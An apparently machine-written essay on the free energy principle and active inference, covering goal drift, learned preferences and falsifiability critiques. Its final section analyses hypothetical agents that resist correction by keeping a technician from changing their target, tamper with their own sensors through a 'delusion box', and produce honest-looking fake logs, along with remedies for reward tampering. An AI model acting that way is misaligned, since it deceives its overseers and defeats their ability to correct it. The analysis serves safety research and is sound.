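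Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend the predictive account by giving priority to certain predictions, which they call "first priors". An agent with such priorities would know which mismatches to remove by acting. Its goals would be stable only if experience could not change the priorities.

### Goals that give way

Van de Cruys and colleagues write that few of our goals are absolute and that direction of fit is "a constant negotiation, rather than set in stone". Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds that she isn't that good at it and lowers her expectations. Her goal has become more like a belief. Whether an agent acts on an expectation or revises it depends on how confident the agent is that it can reach the expected state by its own actions.

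This plausibly describes how people give up ambitions, but it is a problem for a designer because the goal weakens when it is hard to achieve. Suppose the heating controller predicts 20 degrees and the room is at 12. Every hour, the controller lowers its prediction by a tenth of the gap, while the heater raises the temperature by three tenths of the gap. The prediction and the temperature meet at 18 degrees. With a weaker heater that closes only a tenth of the gap each hour, they meet at 16. If the heater is broken, the prediction falls to 12, and the controller has no prediction error even though the house is still cold.

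If the agent removes a share *a* of the gap between its goal and its current state by revising the goal, and a share *b* by acting, it abandons *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the original goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, which would make *a* very small for hunger and thirst. A designer could do the same for an artificial agent by fixing *a* at zero. The target would then stay where the designer put it, and the agent could reduce the gap only by acting.

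### Predictions that people hope are wrong

If predictions act as goals, an agent may also pursue outcomes it expects but doesn't want, as in the earlier example of the person who expects to drink too much at a party. Sun and Firestone add cases that have little to do with self-control. Someone who expects a stock market crash doesn't try to cause one, and someone who expects their favoured politician to lose doesn't campaign for the opponent.

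They consider two replies. The first is that people don't know their own predictions, so the partygoer who says "I'll drink too much" really predicts something else. This requires an implausible degree of self-ignorance. The second is that the prediction has two parts, "I'll drink too much, or I'll prevent it". But then something has to determine which part the person tries to make true, and this reply doesn't obviously help with the crash or the election.

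The agent avoids this difficulty by keeping its forecast separate from its target. Suppose the partygoer forecasts a 70% chance of drinking too much with a full wallet and a 30% chance with only a little cash. If the target probability is 5%, the forecast's divergence from the target is 1.50 nats with a full wallet and 0.32 with a little cash, so the person leaves most of the money at home. If the 70% forecast is itself the target, the divergence is zero with a full wallet and 0.34 with a little cash, so the person takes the full wallet. Similarly, a delivery robot that used its forecast of breakages as its target would resist improvements in its own driving.

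### A separate preference distribution

Active inference models that plan with expected free energy already keep the agent's preferences separate from what it has learned about the world. Junker and colleagues point out that these models store the learned information in two tables, one linking hidden states to observations and the other describing how states follow one another. A third table holds the preferred outcomes. The usual learning rules update the first two tables but not the third.

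Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. The agent learns to expect blue everywhere, but still prefers red. Suppose the target is 90% red and 10% blue, and the agent starts with one imaginary sighting of each colour. After 50 blue sightings, its forecast is 98% blue. The target is still 90% red, and the all-blue world diverges from it by 2.30 nats for as long as that world lasts, so the agent has a reason to open any door it discovers that might lead to something red.

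In a common version of this design, described by Da Costa and colleagues, the designer fixes the preferences over observations, makes the observations that stand for reward the most preferred, and lets the agent learn which states produce them. But if the agent often misjudges which state it is in, it will associate reward with the wrong states. A delivery robot that confuses two gates might keep going to the wrong one even though its target hasn't changed. A fixed target prevents goal drift, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the accuracy of its model.

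### Whether desires are a kind of prediction

Clark (2020) argues in *Beyond Desire?* that desires emerge from webs of prior beliefs, and that a single construct can serve as both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues explain that, under this proposal, a person who wants something predicts what they would observe if they already had it, then acts to remove the resulting prediction error. The proposal is appealing because it is simple, since one process would account for perception, movement and motivation.

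Yon and colleagues think this simplification loses too much, because some conditions are hard to describe without separating what a person expects from what drives them. Some people with drug addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. Klein had already argued in *What do predictive coders want?* that purely predictive accounts of motivation either fit the evidence badly or require impossibly large computations.

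Others deny that active inference does away with desires. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) responds to the worry that the mathematics contains no term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues' summary, the paper identifies terms in the formula for expected free energy that do what desires do. Junker and colleagues agree, and add that the word "belief" has caused much of the confusion. In this literature, it means any probability distribution, which can function as a belief or a desire depending on how the agent uses it.

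In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) state that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical distinction between beliefs, which are the agent's estimates of hidden states, and desires, which are its preferences over observations. Friston co-authored both this paper and the 2020 reply in which Van de Cruys and colleagues wrote that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. The two statements are compatible if the first describes one class of models and the second describes the mathematics they share. The first is more useful to a designer because it identifies the part of the agent that has to stay fixed.

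Wilson and colleagues also measure an agent's empowerment, meaning how much its actions can influence what it observes next. In a small maze, they calculate that empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 bits after the agent enters an arm it can't leave, and about 1.58 bits after it has looked at a cue. They argue that as empowerment rises, outside restrictions lose their effect and people have to govern agents by shaping their preferences. The calculation supports the claim that information can give an agent more control, but the paper doesn't test any method of governing agents. Shaping an agent's preferences also gives people lasting control only if the agent's later learning doesn't change those preferences.

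### Preferences learned from experience

In some models, the agent revises its preferences as it learns. Sajid and colleagues gave their agent a second kind of learning, in which it counts the outcomes it experiences and comes to prefer the more frequent ones. They tested it on a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. An agent that reaches either square stays there for the rest of the episode.

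In one set of runs, the agent fell into the hole first and spent the remaining steps observing itself there, so it learned to prefer holes and sought them out. In another set, it kept finding the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. When the agent also had to learn about the lake, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole, which Sajid and colleagues describe as the agent concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

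They don't regard this as a malfunction, because they define success for an active inference agent as learning a consistent set of behaviours and maintaining them. They also acknowledge that "ulterior motives" would be undesirable in an agent meant to solve a task someone else had specified. By their definition, a hole-seeker has a stable goal once it has finished learning, but its designer had no say in that goal.

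Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) later scaled up the method in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They trained a neural network to model the environment, then froze it so that any later change in behaviour had to come from the preferences. On a larger frozen lake that never changed, the agents grew more confident in their preferences and kept to a small area. They explored most widely when the layout changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they ignored the changes and went directly to one of two favourite places.

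Sajid, Tigas and colleagues also put agents in a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this partly to how quickly the agents accumulated preferences and partly to how few distinct situations the room offered. They say the method is unsuitable where people need to control the agent, as with autonomous vehicles, unless someone supervises the learning of precise preferences. In another experiment, removing accumulated preferences made the agents explore consistently. Forgetting can therefore prevent an agent from settling, but it doesn't give the agent a goal that the designer chose.

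Junker and colleagues object to the learning rule itself. They imagine an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant, which orders at random and keeps a tally. It happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life. The tally doesn't record whether the food tasted good, which a person can tell from a single bite. They also argue that keeping preferences and expectations in separate tables doesn't help if the same evidence updates both by the same rule, because the preferences will then converge on the expectations.

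### A target that counts outcomes

A small calculation shows how fast such a target can move. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot wants 90% of parcels to arrive intact and expresses this as 9 imaginary intact parcels and 1 broken one. The robot adds each real delivery to the count, and its target for the next parcel is the current proportion of intact parcels. Then its gripper develops a fault and breaks every parcel until a technician repairs it.

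| When the technician repairs the gripper | Intact : broken in the count | Target for intact parcels | Share a matcher then breaks | Share a maximizer then breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any breakages | 9 : 1 | 90% | 10% | None |
| After 10 breakages | 9 : 11 | 45% | 55% | All |
| After 40 breakages | 9 : 41 | 18% | 82% | All |

After 40 breakages, the repaired robot could deliver every parcel safely, but if it matches its target, it deliberately breaks about 82% of them. Its divergence is zero from the current target but 1.44 nats from the designer's original target. New deliveries don't move the target back toward the original, because each batch has roughly the proportions already in the count. The proportion drifts randomly for a while and usually settles with between 10% and 30% of parcels intact.

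A maximizer does worse because it always produces the most probable outcome under its target. It therefore breaks every parcel, and each breakage strengthens its preference for broken ones. After another 100 deliveries, its target for intact parcels has fallen to 6%. Eight breakages are enough to erase the original 9 to 1 preference for intact parcels and leave the two outcomes level.

If the designer expresses no preference and starts the count at 1 to 1, the first parcel determines the maximizer's goal. The matcher follows a process called Pólya's urn, so its eventual share of intact parcels is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100%. In both cases, early accidents determine the goal, much as they did for the hole-seekers and Frisbee-seekers on the frozen lake.

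Larger starting counts slow the drift. With 900 imaginary intact parcels and 100 broken ones, 40 breakages lower the target only to 87%. The size of the count plays the same role as precision. Experience barely changes a target with a very large count, and an infinite count fixes the target completely. With any finite count, the target still shifts substantially if the fault lasts long enough.

### When the target is also the world model

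In Hafner and colleagues' framework, the target distribution is also the agent's world model, so its predictions improve as the agent brings the world closer to it. The agent eventually settles in what they call a niche, where it can keep going despite disturbances and encounters inputs in proportion to how well it can learn to understand them. It avoids inputs its model could never predict.

Hafner and colleagues suggest giving agents flexible models, which assign a reasonable probability to many different histories and so allow large niches. The reward for information discourages the agent from settling in a trivial niche such as a dark room. They see this as a way to build adaptable agents for which task rewards are optional. But the niche depends on what the model can learn and what the environment allows, so it may not include the particular task someone wants done.

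Such an agent's goal may not drift at all. Hafner and colleagues can treat the model's unknown parameters as latents under a fixed target, so that learning changes the agent's estimates of those parameters but not the target. The counting robot can be described the same way. One fixed distribution over whole histories, in which each breakage makes further breakages more probable, generates all the percentages in the table. A robot that matches this distribution never changes its goal and is dynamically consistent for the same reason as any agent that matches whole histories, but it still breaks most of the parcels after the repair. A guarantee that the target won't change is therefore of little use to a designer who hasn't checked what the target makes probable after a run of bad luck.

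Hafner and colleagues also let the designer multiply the model by a fixed reward factor, exp(r(x)), so that part of the target does not depend on learning. Suppose the robot's model starts with 5 intact parcels and 5 broken ones, and the reward factor multiplies the odds that a parcel is intact by nine. The initial target is again 90% intact. After 40 breakages, the model's forecast is 10% intact and the target is 50%, so the repaired robot delivers about half of its parcels safely. Because this exceeds the forecast, the forecast rises. This raises the target, and the robot delivers more parcels intact. After roughly 700 further parcels, the forecast is 90% and the target is 99%.

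Fixing the reward lets the robot recover from the fault, but the target keeps rising past the 90% the designer asked for, towards 100%. This would happen even if the gripper had never failed. When a reward is converted to a target, a penalty for leaving the base distribution keeps the agent from simply maximizing reward. Here the base is the learned model, which is continually updated to match the agent's behavior, so the penalty shrinks and the matcher gradually becomes a reward maximizer. To keep the 90/10 mixture, the designer would have to freeze both the base and the reward, and let the robot learn its forecasts in a separate model.

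## Whether the free energy principle can be tested

The free energy principle is supposed to hold for any system that persists, so it covers both the robot that counts its own breakages and the robot with a frozen 90/10 target, even though they behave very differently once a technician has repaired the gripper. Many critics conclude that no observation could count against the principle. Proponents often agree but don't regard this as a fault. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, reports that critics mainly object to the principle's generality, and that Friston considers it mathematics, for which falsifiability isn't a clear goal.

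People on both sides use the name "free energy principle" for three claims. The mathematical principle is a theorem about systems that meet certain conditions. A process model describes how a particular brain, animal or machine perceives, learns and acts, and active inference supplies many such models. The general thesis is that minimizing free energy explains all behaviour. Sun and Firestone quote a version by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in which it explains "everything about the mind".

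| Claim | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| Mathematical principle | A system that meets the stated conditions but doesn't behave as the theorem requires |
| Process model | Measurements of the brain, animal or machine that it describes |
| General thesis | Behaviour that minimizing free energy can't explain, provided someone fixes the model and target beforehand |

### Every settled system matches some target

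The argument that the general thesis is trivial needs only a few steps:

1. Once a system's behaviour has settled down, its outcomes have some actual distribution p.
2. We may choose any distribution as the target, including p.
3. The KL divergence of p from itself is zero, the lowest possible value.
4. Every settled system therefore minimizes its divergence from some target.

Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence can describe any such system "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target". They see this as an advantage because they want one language for comparing many objectives. But it also means that the statement "this agent minimizes a divergence" rules out no behavior. It is true of a robot that delivers 90% of its parcels intact, one that breaks 90% of them, and one that never leaves its charging station.

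Restricting step 2 gives the statement some content. For example, someone might predict before a trial that a robot will match a target of 90% intact parcels, with each delivery independent. If only 70 of the next 100 parcels arrive intact, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a robot that matched the target would do this badly in only about one in 40 million trials of 100 parcels. Someone could then change the target to 70% and still say that the robot minimizes a divergence, but the original prediction would have failed.

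Expected utility theory has the same weakness. Whatever an agent did, it maximized a utility function that gives 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other. Economists make the theory testable by requiring one set of preferences to account for several choices. Experimenters using this requirement found that people violate the independence axiom.

Sun and Firestone compare free energy with reinforcement in the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by the rewards that had followed it in the past. When people talk to themselves or play music alone, without any visible reward, Skinner held that they reinforce themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that "reinforcement" then no longer named anything an observer could identify separately from the behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same pattern in the optimistic predictions that are supposed to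 get people out of the dark room. If a theory needs another built-in prediction for every behaviour it can't otherwise explain, it may be false, because people don't have all those predictions, or true only because someone added whatever predictions it needed.

### The derivation

The mathematical principle is less empty than the triviality argument suggests, because it comes with conditions. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, start from a system that moves under fixed forces and random disturbances. They assume that it has reached a steady state, in which the long-run probability p*(x) of each state x no longer changes. The average motion from any state x is then

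f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇I(x), where I(x) = −log p*(x)

I(x) is the surprisal of the state, and ∇I(x) points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. Γ measures the strength of the random disturbances, and the term containing it moves the system towards states with lower surprisal, which are more probable. The term containing Q moves the system between states with equal surprisal.

A cup of coffee obeys this equation. It cools to room temperature and then fluctuates slightly around it. In the long run, room temperature is the coffee's most probable state, so its surprisal falls as it cools. This is correct, but it only restates that the coffee moves towards the states it ends up in.

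The derivation goes further by adding a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between a system and its surroundings. For a heating controller, the internal states are those of its circuits, and the external states are those of the room and the weather. The blanket consists of sensory states (the thermometer reading) and active states (the heater setting). Once we know the states of the blanket, examining the circuits adds nothing to what we know about the room:

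p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and a distribution over external states. We can therefore treat the average internal state as representing that distribution, as if it were the controller's belief about the room. When the blanket state changes, the average internal state changes too, as if the controller were updating its belief.

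Friston's *The Physics of ‘As If’* explains that the words "as if" refer to a mathematical equivalence, which means that at a suitable scale one can describe a brain's activity exactly as inference. Friston compares this to astronomers treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, which is exact for its orbit but no use for choosing a landing site among the craters. Describing a system as inference is limited in the same way. An engineer who wants to know what a heating controller will do when its switch sticks has to study the switch, because knowing that the controller behaves as if it expected 20 degrees doesn't help.

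The triviality argument applies again to how the derivation defines the agent's goal. Friston and colleagues write that the steady-state distribution encodes the system's goal states. If so, the target is whatever distribution the system settles into, and any system that settles has reached its goal by definition.

### Errors in the derivation

Mathematicians can refute a theorem without an experiment. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, did so for the version that Friston published in 2013. They found that different papers define the Markov blanket in two ways. One definition restricts direct influence, so that internal and external states may affect each other only through the blanket. The other is the statistical independence in the equation above. They constructed systems that satisfy either definition without the other.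 They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma, which states that one can rewrite the motion of internal and active states as a descent on free energy. Taken literally, the lemma fails even for some systems that satisfy both definitions.

Another objection is that descending free energy doesn't show that a system's beliefs are correct. Free energy is surprisal plus the KL divergence between the system's belief and the correct one. According to the derivation, if the system moves as if it were descending free energy and also descends surprisal, the divergence doesn't affect the motion, so the belief is correct. But a constant divergence doesn't affect the motion either, even when the belief is wrong. Suppose that, for any thermometer reading, the correct belief about the outdoor temperature is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The controller's belief has the same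 shape but is always 6 degrees too warm. The divergence is then 6²/(2 × 2²) = 4.5 nats at every reading, so the controller still descends free energy despite its error.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of the observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They said the principle applies only where both definitions of the blanket hold, and conceded that early papers had not made this explicit. They found the possibility of a constant gap unremarkable, since such a gap separates exact from approximate inference. That answer leaves the mathematics intact but weakens the interpretation, because the gap has no upper limit and "approximate inference" would therefore include beliefs that are badly wrong.

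The added conditions also have odd consequences in some versions of the principle. Biehl and colleagues showed that under one set of assumptions used in later work, sensory states cannot influence internal states directly. The four kinds of state form a chain, with the active states between the sensory and internal ones, which makes it doubtful that "sensory" is still the right word. Friston and colleagues accept the chain as a special case and illustrate it with a simple cell, but they allow direct sensory influence in the general case.

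In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined linear systems, which are simple enough to analyse in detail. They argued that the principle's conditions are more restrictive than proponents usually assume, and that it is often uninformative about how a system moves. Millidge and Buckley also co-wrote the curiosity reply to the dark room problem, so this criticism came partly from people who work with active inference. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel agreed that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how a system's most probable state moves, but thought the critics had misread the relation between surprisal and free energy.

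Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, concedes that the critics' derivations are largely correct and that the usual formulation, which assigns probabilities to states, is inappropriate for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel conjectures that formulating the principle in terms of whole paths would restore its explanatory power, and expects the principle to hold regardless. Mathematicians often legitimately repair a theorem by changing its assumptions. But someone who expects the principle to survive whatever happens to its current formulation is no longer defending a particular theorem.

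Whether real systems meet the conditions is an empirical question. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to a critique by Raja and colleagues. It summarizes their argument as saying that the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, and so doesn't apply to some interesting systems that have none. The paper accepts the logic but denies that systems without blankets are common. It cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables in a system grows. However, that work uses "soft" blankets, which are not completely sealed, and measures how much they leak with an index that is zero for a strict blanket.

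Soft blankets extend the principle to more systems, but if nearly every large system has one, having one doesn't distinguish a brain from a weather front. Also, a result proved for sealed blankets holds only approximately for soft ones, which leak, so applying it to them requires showing that a small leak causes only a small error.

The steady state raises the same difficulty. Animals age and die, so none is strictly in a steady state, and a caterpillar survives by leaving its usual states to become a butterfly. A defender of the principle can count both stages as usual for the species, or treat the animal as roughly steady over a few hours. Both are reasonable, but they let the modeller decide what counts as persisting. The principle also describes survivors in retrospect, so an animal's low surprisal so far doesn't imply that it will survive the winter.

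### The reply that it is a framework

Seth and colleagues call the principle a framework, "not a testable hypothesis in and of itself", and say its value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates. They refer to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists judge a research programme by whether the models built around its core keep predicting new facts or keep changing to accommodate old ones, rather than by trying to refute the core.

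Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever". They point out that reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the thesis that reinforcement accounts for everything people do is falsifiable. They likewise ask which mental phenomena the free energy framework is useful for, and why anyone should adopt it when there are many unfalsifiable ways to redescribe the mind. Skinner at least had a reason for talking only about reinforcement, since he believed that inner mental states were not a fit subject for science.

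Defenders often compare the principle with the principle of least action in physics, according to which a moving object follows a path that makes a certain quantity stationary. Physicists don't test that principle on its own. They write down a formula for a particular system, derive the system's motion from it and test the result. The comparison is fair in that respect, but physicists value least action because short formulas describe a great many systems and because they have used the principle to make discoveries.

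We can compare explanations that no observation can strictly refute by the length of the formula each one requires. Suppose one robot breaks exactly every tenth parcel, and another breaks a tenth of its parcels at random. If the target gives each parcel an independent 90% chance of arriving intact, recording 1,000 deliveries takes about 469 bits for either robot. We can't expect to do better for the random robot, so the target describes it well. For the regular robot, the rule "break every tenth parcel" takes only a few dozen bits and describes the deliveries completely. A target over whole histories could give this pattern a probability of 1, but only if we first wrote the rule into it. The statement "it minimizes a divergence" is equally true of both robots, but the simple target is informative only for the random one.

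*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) gives the harshest verdict on the principle's record. It argues that proponents count every outcome as support, that they present ordinary feedback control as "active inference", and that the principle has not produced "a single novel, testable, and non-retrofit prediction about brain or behavior". It calls on neuroscientists to retire the principle as a scientific framework. The first two complaints are fair when someone offers the principle alone as an explanation. The third is about the record of the process models, so it has to be weighed against the evidence for them. Even if it is right, a lack of successful new predictions does not show that none can be made.

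Some defenders who work on AI safety value the principle for its generality. They argue that nobody knows what design future AI systems will have, so a vocabulary for beliefs and goals that fits any of them would be useful. They also concede that the principle alone contains no preferences about the future and no rule for choosing actions, both of which active inference adds.

### How a process model can fail

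Suppose an animal chooses between foods and always gets the one it chose. In a typical active inference model, the expected free energy G of choosing a food is minus the log of its target probability. The animal chooses each food with probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ measures how consistently it follows its preferences. If it picks apples over bread 75% of the time, and bread over carrots 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The model then requires it to pick apples over carrots with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, for any target and any γ. An animal that picks apples over carrots only 60% of the time doesn't fit the model.

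A defender could still say that the animal's target changed between choices, or that habit interfered. But an experimenter can check these further claims by mixing up the order of the choices or using unfamiliar foods.

Passing this test would not favour active inference over its rivals. A reinforcement learner that chooses each food with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward would produce the same percentages. Kearney notes that some researchers consider active inference unfalsifiable because its predictions differ too little from those of other theories. Kearney disagrees and points to recent attempts to compare it with rival accounts of cognition.

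An experimenter can tell theories apart only where their predictions differ, as they do for the delivery robot's scanners. An agent that only matches reports is indifferent between driving fast with the accurate scanner and driving slowly with the faulty one, whereas an active inference agent with γ = 1 picks the accurate scanner 58% of the time. If the experimenter can adjust γ freely afterwards, some value of γ will fit any result between 50% and 100%, so they have to estimate γ from other choices first. Seth and colleagues say that experiments of this kind can distinguish between versions of expected free energy.

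### Neurons in a dish

The most direct attempts to test these ideas use living neurons grown on a grid of electrodes, which researchers use to stimulate the cells and record their responses. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015), Isomura and colleagues stimulated rat neurons with mixtures of hidden signals. Blind source separation means recovering the original signals from the mixtures without being told what they were. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond selectively to one of the hidden sources. Isomura and colleagues attribute this to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, and call the results "entirely consistent with the free-energy principle".

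The results are consistent with the free energy principle, but they are also consistent with Hebbian plasticity alone, an idea decades older. They are weak evidence for the principle because, if the neurons had failed to separate the signals, a proponent could have reconciled that result with the principle by concluding that the neurons embodied a different model of their inputs.

Later papers made more specific claims. In *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, Isomura and Friston (2018) used a simulated network to work out how an ideal Bayesian observer would encode the sources of the stimulation, then asked whether these ideal responses could account for those they had recorded from a culture. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) continued this work in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, using stimuli built from two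 hidden sources. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence so far that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference.

This is a better test than consistency with the bare principle, because an ideal observer for stated sources predicts particular responses, and the cultures might not have produced them. But it tests a model of how these networks encode two sources. A mismatch would have counted against that model without affecting whether the mathematical principle is true. The 2023 paper's title therefore overstates the result, unless "validation" means only that the principle has led to a model that works.

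These cultures could not influence their stimulation. DishBrain, which Kagan and colleagues describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), gives neurons that ability. According to *Playing Brains*, the team placed about a million cortical cells on each electrode array and marked out a sensory area and a motor area. Some cells came from rodent embryos and others from human stem cells. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* explains that using both allowed the researchers to check whether the learning occurred across species and preparation methods. Electrical signals carried information about a simulated game of Pong to the sensory area, activity in the motor area moved the paddle, and the system gave feedback on success by providing or withholding stimulation.

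Kagan and colleagues report that the cultures appeared to learn within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions. Further experiments indicated that the cultures needed structured feedback on the consequences of their actions to improve. The improvement was small, and even late in a session the cultures returned the ball only about once on average before missing.

Active inference can explain the learning if hitting the ball made the cultures' input more predictable than missing it did, because neurons that act to reduce surprisal would then come to hit the ball more often. The comparison with controls could have contradicted this prediction about the effect of feedback. But a hypothesis that certain kinds of stimulation reinforce or weaken the activity that preceded them could predict much the same result. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the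 predictability of the feedback while holding constant its other properties, such as strength, timing and duration.

Kearney cites further experiments on cultures in which Bayesian surprise, the amount by which a model changes when it receives new data, rose and fell with a measure called Φ (rank correlation 0.879). Φ comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness with quite different starting assumptions. Kearney takes the correlation as a sign that the theories share some mathematics. If they do, data of this kind can fit both theories, so it can't show that one is right and the other wrong.

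### Consequences for an agent's goals

An unrestricted principle can't guarantee that an agent's goals will be stable. The counting robot's share of intact parcels falls from 90% to 18% after a fault. If we infer its target from its behaviour, the target also changes from 90% to 18%, so the divergence is zero both before and after the fault, and we never detect a failure. If the designer has written down 90% as the target, the divergence grows after the fault, and the designer can set an alarm for it.

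Minimizing surprise does not by itself make an agent accept correction. A robot that stops when its owner tells it to and a robot that ignores its owner can each be in a steady state, and each then has low surprisal relative to its own usual behaviour. A claim that an active inference agent will accept correction must therefore rest on something else, such as a target distribution that makes obeying its owner highly probable. Anyone who makes this claim should specify the target, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and which parts of the agent change as it learns.

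Engineers lose little by giving up the unrestricted principle. Biehl and colleagues point out that their objections don't affect work that assumes an agent minimizes free energy, since such work doesn't need to derive that behaviour from physics. Friston and colleagues call the principle itself "just a theoretical exercise" and say that things become more interesting when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system from it. The designer has then chosen a target and an algorithm, so others can test whether the agent keeps to the target after a fault, a change of surroundings or a long period of learning.

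## Tampering, resource-seeking and self-preservation

Even with the right reward, a maximizer might tamper with the reward signal, gather resources without limit or resist shutdown. A matching agent could have similar problems even if its designer specified the right target and learning never changed it. How serious these problems are depends largely on whether the target is a distribution over observations, states of the world or whole histories.

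### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to pass observations through unchanged or replace them with anything else. The box represents the many ways a capable agent might control its own inputs, such as by rewiring a sensor.

They compared four idealized agents. The reward learner uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. The goal seeker, whose goal is a pattern of observations, has the box produce that pattern. The prediction seeker has the box produce easily predicted observations, like those it would get in a dark room. Only the knowledge seeker makes no lasting use of the box, because it cannot learn anything about the outside world from the box. The reward learner can leave its other inputs unchanged and still observe the world,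 but the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations of the world with the box's output.

An agent that matches a target over observations is most like the goal seeker. For example, the delivery robot might have a target of 90% "intact" reports and 10% "broken" ones. It can program the box to draw reports at random from the target, which gives a KL divergence of exactly zero whatever happens to the parcels, as warming the thermometer did for the heating controller. Reports from actual deliveries rarely match the target as closely. If the robot's best driving delivers 80% of parcels intact, its divergence is 0.044 nats per parcel, or 4.4 nats over 100 independent deliveries.

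If the robot can reach 90% by driving honestly, the matcher scores zero either way and has no reason to use the box, whereas a maximizer rewarded for intact reports would still use it. But if the robot has even a slight preference for saving electricity, the matcher would choose the box too. Its tampering would also be harder to detect, because the box would produce a log that looks just like that of a robot doing its job. A maximizer's box would report every parcel intact, which might make the owner suspicious.

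Active inference ranks the plans differently because it credits only variety that informs the agent about hidden states. The table gives scores in nats for a target over reports, and lower scores are better. The maximizer's score is the average surprisal under the target.

| Plan | Maximizing | Matching | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive as well as possible (80% intact) with an accurate scanner | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
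| Have the box report every parcel intact | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Have the box draw reports at random from the target | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

The active inference agent drives honestly as long as it can deliver more than about 73% of parcels intact. Otherwise, it would do better to have the box report every parcel intact. It could also reduce its expected free energy to zero by filling the box with a long list of random reports without reading the list. This works if its model treats the list as a hidden state of the world, because every report then gives it information about the list.

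### Targets over states of the world

The obvious remedy is to define the target over the parcels themselves instead of the reports. The robot then predicts that using the box would leave just as many parcels broken, so the box brings it no closer to its target. Bill Hibbard proposed the same idea for utility maximizers. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls it the natural way to avoid wireheading, but notes that it requires an accurate model of the environment. An agent without one has more basic problems, such as hurting itself by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one. But a model can be good in most respects and still be wrong about the sensors. A robot that believes its scanner is always right, even when the box is on, would expect the box to produce intact parcels.

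In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed when reward maximizers have an incentive to tamper. They distinguish tampering with the inputs to the reward function, as in the delusion box, from tampering with the function itself. One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a reward can in principle identify honest work, but writing it could be as hard as programming the behaviour directly. The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world.

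Belief-based rewards depend on how the agent encodes its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A target over states has the same weakness if retraining changes which internal variable stands for an intact parcel.

For tampering with the reward function itself, Everitt and colleagues compare several remedies:

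| Remedy | How the agent judges its plans | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward, anticipating changes | By today's reward function, knowing that a later one may guide its later actions | It protects today's function, even from its user |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | By today's reward function, as if that function would guide all its later actions | It does not prepare for updates |
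| Direct learning | By its estimate of the reward that the user intends | It may press the user for information, and a wrong model of the user misleads it |
| Counterfactual reward | By the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | It may ignore a genuine update |

In one example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the function. An agent that anticipates this correction avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the effect of future changes to its reward function has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

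Everitt and colleagues analyze only reward maximizers, but similar reasoning applies to a matcher. If a technician plans to change the robot's target from 90% intact parcels to 99%, the robot's incentives depend on which target it uses to judge its plans. If it uses whatever target it will have later, it can reach zero divergence by rewriting the target to fit what it already does. If it uses today's target and anticipates the change, it predicts a divergence of 0.071 nats after the update, so it has a reason to keep the technician away. If it uses today's target and assumes it always will, it has no reason to interfere. Matching alone therefore doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with its target or make it accept corrections.

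### Beliefs that lean towards the target

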